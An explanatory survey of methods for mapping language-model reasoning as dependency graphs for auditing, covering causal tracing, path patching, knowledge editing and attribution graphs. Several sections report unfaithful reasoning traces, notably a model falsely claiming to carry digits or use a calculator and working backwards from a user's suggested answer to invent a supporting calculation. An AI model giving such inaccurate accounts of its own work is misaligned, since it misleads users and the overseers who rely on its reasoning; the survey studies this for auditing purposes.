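# Representing AI Reasoning as Dependency Graphs for Auditing and Debugging

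## What a graph of a model's reasoning shows

A dependency graph of an AI model's reasoning is a diagram showing which parts of the reasoning depend on which others. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now commonly write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call the reasoning trace or chain of thought. Anyone who has to vouch for the answer will want to know which parts of the working it depends on, and researchers have tried to draw those dependencies as a graph. Some start from the numerical activity inside the model. Others change or delete parts of the trace and observe how the model's later output changes, or have a person or a second model read the trace.

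People already treat traces as explanations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. They estimate that in 21.7% of them, the main method or a safety argument relied on the trace as an account of what the model had computed. They argue that nobody should rely on traces this way without further checks.

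### How a trace comes about

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a single pass through a fixed stack of layers, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, and the whole sequence so far becomes the input for the next pass. Within a pass, information moves up the stack and never down, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, build on this to argue that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning has to pass through the trace. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that where a trace raises accuracy above what the model could reach without its content, later tokens have to use earlier ones, in a chain that gets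 longer as the input does.

So the model does some of the work of solving a hard problem in its trace, though not every line has to be part of that work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the longest chain of elementary operations in a single pass of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, at no more than 11,662. This is an upper bound rather than a measure of what the model actually does, but it is far too high to rule out a small multiplication that the model never writes down.

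Length makes a reasoning trace hard to audit from its text alone. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) collected 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model working on difficult mathematics problems, and the average trace ran to 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. An auditor can read that much, but any sentence may depend on any earlier one, which makes about 10,300 pairs to consider, and the text marks few of the links. Current models write far more in total. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counted 54.3 million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over one run of its test suite, about 13,000 times the length of that average trace, and the median for comparable models was higher.

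### The pens example

A graph consists of nodes and the arrows between them, called edges. In a graph of a trace, a node is usually a step (one unit of the trace, most often a sentence), and an edge from A to B means that B depends on A. A graph with no loops, meaning no path along the arrows that returns to its starting node, is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Traces seem to suit this form. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) points out that a step can use only the question and the steps before it, so a loop would require a step to use text the model had not yet written.

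Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 6 pens and 5 loose pens, and someone asks a model for the total. The model writes four steps and then answers 77:

1. 12 × 6 = 62
2. 62 + 5 = 67
3. wait, 12 × 6 = 72
4. 72 + 5 = 77

The graph has a node for each fact in the question (12 boxes, 6 pens per box, 5 loose pens), one for each step and one for the answer. Arrows run from the boxes and the pens per box to step 1, and from step 1 and the loose pens to step 2, where that branch ends. Arrows also run from the boxes and the pens per box to step 3, from step 3 and the loose pens to step 4, and from step 4 to the answer. No arrow runs from step 1 to step 3, because step 3 reaches 72 without using the 62 from step 1. Step 3 does correct step 1, however, and a fuller graph would need some way to record that.

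The graph separates a single column of text into two branches, only one of which reaches the answer. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) describes a linear trace as a projection of an underlying dependency structure, so several differently worded traces may share one graph. In practice, steps that don't lead to the answer often make little difference to it. Liu, Zhang and Lei deleted these steps and had models answer again from the remaining ones. In eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point.

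Each arrow here stands for an immediate dependency. Step 3 affects the answer only through step 4, so an arrow straight from step 3 to the answer would be what Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, call a shortcut. When they gave Llama-3.1-70B the sub-questions and sub-answers of a problem and had it fill in only the arrows, it put a shortcut in place of a proper dependency in 19.2% of its graphs. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference arrows exactly in 98.6% of cases.

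### Four things "depends on" can mean

Even in the pens graph, "step B depends on step A" can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

B may follow logically from A. Liu, Zhang and Lei make this precise by defining the support of a step as a smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, one can derive it locally, meaning in small moves. Step 4 needs step 3 only because of this restriction, since one could otherwise derive 77 directly from the question. One can establish logical dependence by checking the inference, by hand or by machine, without access to the model. The premises don't have to be true. For example, step 2 follows from step 1, although both are wrong.

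In a second sense, a link between A and B means that a reader thinks B rests on A. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) calls the set of links a reader perceives the narrative, and distinguishes it from the model's process. The evidence for these links is what readers report and how far they agree. Often the reader is another model. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), a model lists the earlier steps that each step depends on, meaning that it "uses that step's conclusion as a premise", along with a confidence between 0 and 1. A graph made this way, called a text-derived graph, is meant to show logical dependence but records the reader's interpretation of it.

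Counterfactual dependence, by contrast, means that B would have been different without A. Establishing it requires an intervention, which means changing, removing or blocking one part of a computation to see what else changes. Levy and colleagues delete a single earlier step, keep the others, and let the model write the target step again. If the new version differs in meaning, the target depended on the deleted step. Their test does not work for the step immediately before the target. In the pens example, deleting step 3 returns the model to the end of step 2, the point where it originally wrote step 3.

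A trace is also only one of many that the model might have produced. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later. If the model still answers 77 after someone cuts step 3, that may show only that it noticed its slip a second time. *Ceiling of a Task* raises a further doubt about experiments that erase, truncate or shuffle a trace, because when accuracy drops, the cause may lie in the trace or in the model that has to read what remains of it.

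The last meaning is production, where internal activity caused by A brought about B. Checking this requires looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying digits, as taught in school. It had partly used internal features that worked like a lookup table, which no one could have discovered by reading its explanation.

Production and counterfactual dependence are different, as Mueller (2024) shows in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Neural networks contain a good deal of this kind of redundancy, so a test that removes one component at a time will miss causes that have a backup. Mueller recommends intervening on combinations of components,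 and injecting activity as well as removing it. Even then, the evidence for production consists of many counterfactual tests on the model's internals, so it takes the most work of the four to obtain.

A few assumptions about the pens example show how the meanings differ. Suppose that the slip in step 1 prompted the correction in step 3, and that the model copied the 72 from step 3 into step 4 but would have redone the multiplication if step 3 had been missing. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical trace in which the model never wrote step 3 and went straight from 67 to "72 + 5 = 77".

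| Claim | Follows logically? | Would a reader think so? | Different without it? | Produced by it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 depends on step 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Step 3 depends on step 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Step 4 depends on step 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Step 4 depends on step 1, with step 3 unwritten | No | Quite possibly | No | No |

Barez and colleagues describe real traces in which a model corrects an error without writing the correction down. In one, the model gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later continues with the correct value, 13.

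Counterfactual arrows also don't always chain together, so a path from one step to another doesn't guarantee that the later step depends on the earlier one. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking on the boulder, but nobody would say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. The slip in step 1 plays the same role as the boulder. Without it, the model would not have written "wait", and without the "wait" it might have stopped at 67. Yet the answer does not depend on the slip, since a model that multiplied correctly the first time would also have reached 77.

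Measurements on real traces show this disagreement. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared links read from the text with links measured by intervention and found that they do not align. Liu, Zhang and Lei estimated how much of a model's reliance on its earlier steps goes to steps that do not logically support what comes next. For one Qwen model, the share was about 18% on mathematics problems and 26% on questions that combine facts from several documents. A language model drew the logical graphs in that study, so some of the gap may be due to its mistakes, though the results held when the researchers used a different model to draw them. Even two measures of causal influence in *Thought Anchors* correlate at only about 0.20, partly because one counts indirect effects and the other tries to exclude them.

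Papers do not always keep the meanings separate. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a small Llama model to label the links between pairs of steps from their text, then describes the result as encoding a "causal prior". Because the steps are written in order, an earlier step could have influenced a later one, but a label based only on the text cannot show whether it did.

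### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements. The stated steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must come from those steps rather than from another source, and the explanation must include every critical cause. They apply the fourth requirement, that the reasoning be sound, more loosely, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

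If someone had written "77" beside the pens question and the model had copied it, all four steps could still read exactly the same. The logical graph would then be unchanged too, but it would no longer describe where the answer came from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when the question influences the answer directly, bypassing the trace.

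Researchers disagree about how much an explanation may omit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace is a compressed account, and that failing to mention an influence can make it incomplete without making it false. The same distinction applies to graphs, where an auditor should probably worry more about an invented arrow than a missing one, because the invented arrow indicates support that never existed.

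### Auditing and debugging

People want such graphs for auditing and debugging. An auditor wants to know whether an answer is properly supported, and by what. In the pens example, the graph shows that the answer, 77, has proper support. It depends on steps 3 and 4 and the facts in the question, but not on the false statement in step 1. A flat list of errors in the trace would have flagged step 1 without showing whether the error affected the answer.

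A debugger asks where the reasoning went wrong and what change would repair it. Suppose the model had stopped after step 2 and answered 67. Step 2 adds correctly, but one of the numbers it adds is wrong. An error affects every step downstream of it in the graph, so the debugger has to follow the arrows back to the earliest faulty step, which researchers call error localisation. One repair, used in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), is to cut the trace just before the faulty step and let the model continue from there. Here the faulty step is step 1, so the model would have to start over.

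Logical dependence is very useful for checking whether an argument holds, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on that argument. An auditor needs to know that if, for example, the same model will decide the next thousand cases. Debugging always involves a counterfactual, because engineers repair a step expecting the change to alter the outcome. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace shows no obstacles ahead, so engineers who trust the trace will debug the wrong failure.

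Any graph of a model's reasoning should therefore be judged both on whether it matches the computation and on whether it helps a person find errors. A graph can do one without the other. The pens graph, drawn from the text alone, would lead most people to the 62 within seconds, even if the model had copied its answer from a note in the margin. A complete map of the model's internal activity while it wrote those four lines could be perfectly accurate but have far too many nodes for anyone to read.

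## Causal tracing: finding the internal states that carry a fact

In activation patching, researchers copy internal states from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes, to find out what inside the model produced an answer. The best-known early form is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model retrieves a fact. They used short prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes with "Seattle". The model writes no reasoning here, but recent studies of reasoning traces use the same technique.

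### The three runs

As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, known as a hidden state. The states form a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer, so a ten-token prompt gives 480 states in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Causal tracing measures how much a single cell of this grid matters, and it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
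2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

They repeat the third run for one cell after another. Two differences in probability summarise the results:

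Total effect = P(answer in the clean run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

Indirect effect of a state = P(answer in the corrupted run with that state restored) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

With invented probabilities, the results for the Space Needle might look like this:

| Run | P("Seattle") | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | Total effect 0.80 |
| Corrupted, with the state at the end of "Needle" restored in a middle layer | 0.50 | Indirect effect 0.40 |
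| Corrupted, with the same token restored one layer higher | 0.55 | Indirect effect 0.45 |
| Corrupted, with the state at "is" restored in an early layer | 0.11 | Indirect effect 0.01 |

Restoring the first state recovers half of what the noise destroyed. Indirect effects do not add up to the total effect: the first two sum to 0.85, more than the 0.80 lost, because the lower state feeds into the higher one and both carry much of the same information.

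### Where the effects concentrated

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state had a strong effect in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from there. It also had a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, several words before the answer. Restoring one state there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

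Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's state separately. Restoring the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs there only 1.6. Both figures come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output had almost no effect. The researchers proposed that the middle MLPs look up facts about the subject and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. Traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar.

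Some cases differ from the average. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name.

### From locations to connections

A causal trace maps the internal locations that influence one prediction. It shows which states can restore the answer, but not which later states use them. In the pens example, a researcher could corrupt the "12" in the question and find the states that restore "72" in step 3. The resulting heat map would contain no arrow from step 3 to step 4. It would also cover only that one token, so every other token in the reasoning trace would need its own map.

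Path patching tests the connections between components. It changes what a component sends to one chosen receiver, whereas ordinary patching changes what the component sends to everything after it. If the model's answer changes, that connection matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small, a smaller sibling of GPT-2 XL, chooses the name that ends a sentence. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Working backwards from the model's output, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units within an attention layer that move information between tokens.

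Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths. Their simplest example is a network of two layers, each of which adds its output to its input. The input can reach the output through both layers, through either one alone, or through neither. They give each of the four routes its own copy of the input, so they can corrupt one route and leave the other three intact. The method also measures how incomplete an explanation is. In a small two-layer model, the standard explanation of how certain heads continue a repeated phrase accounted for only 28.2% of those heads' effect. Adding more paths raised this to 48.6%.

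The resulting graph has real edges, but they connect parts of the network rather than steps of an argument. Attribution graphs, covered in the next section, also have edges inside the model, but their nodes are recognisable concepts.

### Noise, wording and backups

Causal tracing can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the factual experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The MLP effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it largely disappeared with swaps. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. Meng and colleagues had reported that their results held when they changed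 the noise, but that comparison covered only different kinds of noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts some of the model's internal mechanisms because it produces inputs unlike the training data. They recommend swaps where possible but do not dismiss results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak. They also found that restoring ten layers together, as Meng and colleagues did for MLPs, produced a peak 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. A sharp peak may therefore reflect the combined effect of several layers.

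The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 for different phrasings of the fact.

Experiments that remove a component have a different problem, because another component may take over. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because heads that had not been copying it began to do so. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model. After they disabled an attention layer, a later one contributed more, and late MLPs that usually lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*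 (2024), Rushing and Nanda observed such repair in several model families on ordinary training text, but its size varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

This is the problem of Suzy and Billy from the previous section, with Billy's rock as the backup. If either of two states is enough for the answer, removing them one at a time reveals neither. Restoring states avoids this problem because restoring either one brings the answer back, but restoring them one at a time misses both when the answer needs them together. Mueller's advice to intervene on combinations therefore applies to both removing and restoring states.

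### Does finding a fact show where to repair it?

Meng and colleagues then used their causal tracing results to guide edits to the model. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Edits in the middle layers worked well, and the researchers took this as support for the view that facts are stored there.

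Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the trace of an individual fact predicts where an edit of that fact will succeed. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J and edited each one at nine different layers. For each layer, they measured the share of the total effect that returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer (0.5 for the first restored state in the table above). They also measured the edit's success, which was the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

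The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default layer for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. If facts were best edited where tracing finds them, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Their tests covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

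They concluded that tracing finds where information about the fact is present during a run, while editing finds where a change can override it. They also suggested, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact. So the finding is stronger evidence against using a trace to choose where to make a repair than against Meng and colleagues' account of how models recall facts.

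*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers an explanation of why edits succeed in the wrong place. Suppose one pattern of activity differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output, while another could change the output but normally stays the same. A patch along a combination of the two uses the difference in the first to activate the second. The model then behaves as if the fact had changed, although neither pattern normally carried it. The paper shows that edits like ROME's can work through such a dormant pattern whether or not the edited weights store the fact.

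*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later made the same point about behaviour more broadly. Wang and Veitch tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activity best separated true answers from false ones. The best edit to those heads worked about as well as retraining the full model, but so did the best edits to 16 heads picked at random. Editing a single head also worked about as well for 5 of the 24 heads tried individually.

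Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, partly defend localisation. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and argue that it favours the components that turn a fact into an answer over those that look the fact up. They used other methods to identify the lookup layers, such as finding where a simple classifier could first read an athlete's sport from the hidden states. After editing models to change the sports of selected athletes, they retrained each model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, against about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Knowing the location helped here, but finding it required evidence about intermediate stages as well as the final answer.

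Despite this dispute, *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, and reports that the peak in one Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after training to follow instructions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the two measures were closely correlated in one model (0.98) but much less so in the other (0.33). A debugger can reasonably use a trace to choose where to try an edit, but has to test the edit too, including on reworded questions and on related facts that should stay the same.

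### Patching a chain of reasoning

Researchers also use patching to test whether a model's answer depends on the steps it wrote. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models puzzles that chain two to six facts about invented names. The model writes down the name it reaches at each step and then answers. For each step, the researchers prepared a second version of the puzzle in which that step leads to a different name, and worked out the final answer that should follow. They then copied the hidden states for the different name into the original run, at the place where the model had written the original name, without changing the visible text.

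In the 4-billion-parameter model, patching at layer 8 of 36 changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patches at a random position. Requiring a particular new answer is a stricter test than checking whether performance drops, since almost any damage can lower performance. The 1.7-billion-parameter model relied less on its written steps, and the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones.

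The researchers also ran the more common test of replacing the name in the text, which changed the larger model's answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps. Part of the gap may instead arise because a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in place in the layers below, where it can still affect later tokens. Even patching the underlying fact in the question produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so a failed patch does not show that the model did not use the step.

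This experiment comes closer to a dependency graph of a trace than the other patching experiments described here. Each successful patch is evidence of a link from one written step to the answer, though it doesn't show which steps lie in between. The puzzles are artificial, so results may differ for mathematics or code.

Other experiments move hidden states from a run with written reasoning into a run where the model has to answer at once. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), states from the middle and later layers changed the output most. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), inserted a single state just before the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Even a state from a trace that ended in a wrong answer could lead the model to the right one. If the pens model had stopped at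 67, its hidden states might still have contained enough information to produce 77. A graph drawn from the text would not show this. But a state that helps in a new run may not have affected the original answer, so the experiment cannot show what that answer depended on.

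## Attribution graphs: tracing one output through a model's features

Patching requires a researcher to choose which internal states to copy and then work out what they represent. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that starts from the concepts active inside a model as it produces one token, and calculates how much each contributed to it. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes include the tokens of the prompt, the possible output tokens and, between them, features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October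 2024.

### Training a readable substitute

The small units in each layer's MLP, called neurons, are poor nodes for a graph. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a transcoder. It computes approximately the same outputs using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

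Training balances two penalties, one on the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output, and one on feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and switches on only if its input passes a threshold. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

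This design makes the graphs shorter. Models often boost the same piece of information in layer after layer, and separate transcoders for each layer need a new feature every time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed that path into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers in the longer one. If the original model works that way too, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

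The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Researchers only need to train the transcoder once per model and can then use it to draw as many graphs as they like.

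### Building the graph for one prompt

A model with transcoders standing in for its MLPs is called a replacement model. It is only a rough copy. The best one for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, a set that left out tokens the original found easy. To study a particular prompt, the researchers make a closer copy in two steps:

1. They measure how far the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's output at each token and layer, and add the difference back as a fixed amount. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes.
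2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from each earlier one, and the scaling factors that normalise the hidden states. Both keep the values they had in the original run.

On that one prompt, the copy now gives exactly the same output as the original, although it may get there by a different route. Freezing also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so that doubling the first feature's activity doubles its contribution to the second. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is therefore a simple product:

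A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is an effective weight that adds up every direct route from the source to the target, including routes through the frozen attention. A source with an activation of 2.0 and an effective weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. If the target's total input is 1.5, the rest comes from other nodes, as in this invented example:

| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Contribution |
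|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Feature B | 4.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Feature C | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.2 |
| Total input to the target | | | 1.5 |

Suppose the target switches on when its input reaches 1.0. Without feature A, its input would be 0.9 and it would stay off, even though feature A supplies less than half of the input. The edges record what contributed to a result, but one still has to calculate or test what would have happened without a given contribution.

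Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm ignores signs and turns each contribution into a share of the target's inputs. Feature A's share is 0.6 out of 2.1, or about 29%. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of a node on the output is the sum over all paths between them. If M is the matrix of shares, a single calculation gives these sums for every pair of nodes:

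M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

A person then has to work out what the remaining features mean by reading passages that activate each one and checking which output tokens it promotes. They group features that play the same role into what the researchers call a supernode. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers combined the three features into one node. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that software had generated, but found human labels more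 reliable. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model works out the state first, and also that it has memorised a similar sentence. On the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-naming group both feed a third group, which promotes "Austin". Other edges run straight from Dallas to Austin.

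These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features but did not change the Texas features. When they suppressed the capital-naming features themselves, the model wrote something that was not a capital.

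They also swapped the intermediate step. They identified features for California using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Like the patching experiment on invented names, this test could succeed only if the model gave one particular new answer. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, notably those that replaced Texas with a place that was not a US state.

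The experiments support the claim that the model used an intermediate Texas step, but they do not rule out that the shortcut also contributed to the answer. The word "Texas" appears nowhere in the text, so a graph drawn from the text alone would have contained only the question and the answer.

A medical prompt about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain and a headache gave a similar result. Asked which other symptom to check, the model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the blood pressure led to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication not mentioned in the prompt, and these led to features for its other symptoms. Suppressing the preeclampsia features made the model suggest decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. Features for such problems had also been active in the original run.

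Interventions like these are weaker evidence than they may appear. The researchers change a feature across a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs there at values calculated in advance, so the effect on its immediate target matches the graph almost by construction. Effects further along are the informative ones, where A affects B, B affects C and C changes the answer. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero because switching them off changed too little, and they suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. However, they labelled and grouped the features before seeing any results, which makes it harder to fit the interpretation to the results.

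### Written arithmetic and internal arithmetic

As mentioned in the first section, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to add 36 and 59 by carrying digits. The attribution graph for this sum has two main parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, and nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

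Suppressing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to 9, but the same logic predicts 92 when the final 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91. An academic citation provided a clearer test. The model predicted the year from the journal's volume number and founding date, and replacing the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

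The model gave its account of carrying when the user asked how it had reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learns to add through a separate process, so its explanation may not match how it adds.

Their second example examines the steps the model wrote before its answer, which is closer to an auditor's problem. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for floor(5 × cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. In a second version of the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. A third version replaced the cosine with an easy square root.

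| Prompt | What the model wrote | What the graph contained |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64, user suggests 4 | The root is 0.8, so the answer is 4 | Features for taking the square root of 64 |
| Cosine, no suggestion | "Using a calculator", the cosine is −0.8939 | No visible calculation, apparently a guess |
| Cosine, user suggests 4 | The cosine is about 0.8, so the answer is 4 | The user's 4, divided by 5 to give 0.8 |

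The cosine is about 0.755, which makes the correct answer 3. In the last row, the model worked backwards from the user's suggestion of 4 and gave a cosine that would lead to 4 when multiplied by 5 in the next step. A graph derived from the text would have an arrow from the cosine to the answer, and the user's suggestion would look like something the model checked at the end. In the attribution graph, the suggestion comes first and the cosine depends on it.

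*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports five interventions on this prompt, each of which suppressed one group of features. Without them, the model gave "8" a 67% probability as the first digit after the decimal point. With them, the top choice became 4 in three cases, 9 in one and 3 in one. The researchers also changed the user's suggestion to 1, 2 and 3. On the cosine problem, the model's working led to the suggested number every time. On the square root problem, it still answered 4, though it sometimes wavered first.

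That last test shows that the answer depended on the suggestion, and anyone can run it without looking inside the model. The graph also showed how the suggestion affected the answer, including the division by 5, but it could not show why the model attended to the suggestion. The middle row is less certain than the other two because the model may have done some calculation that the transcoder failed to capture.

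### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues measured the accuracy of both the transcoders and individual graphs. The transcoders' average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the more realistic case. Each graph gets two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. It is stricter because a path is lost if it meets an error node anywhere along the way. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

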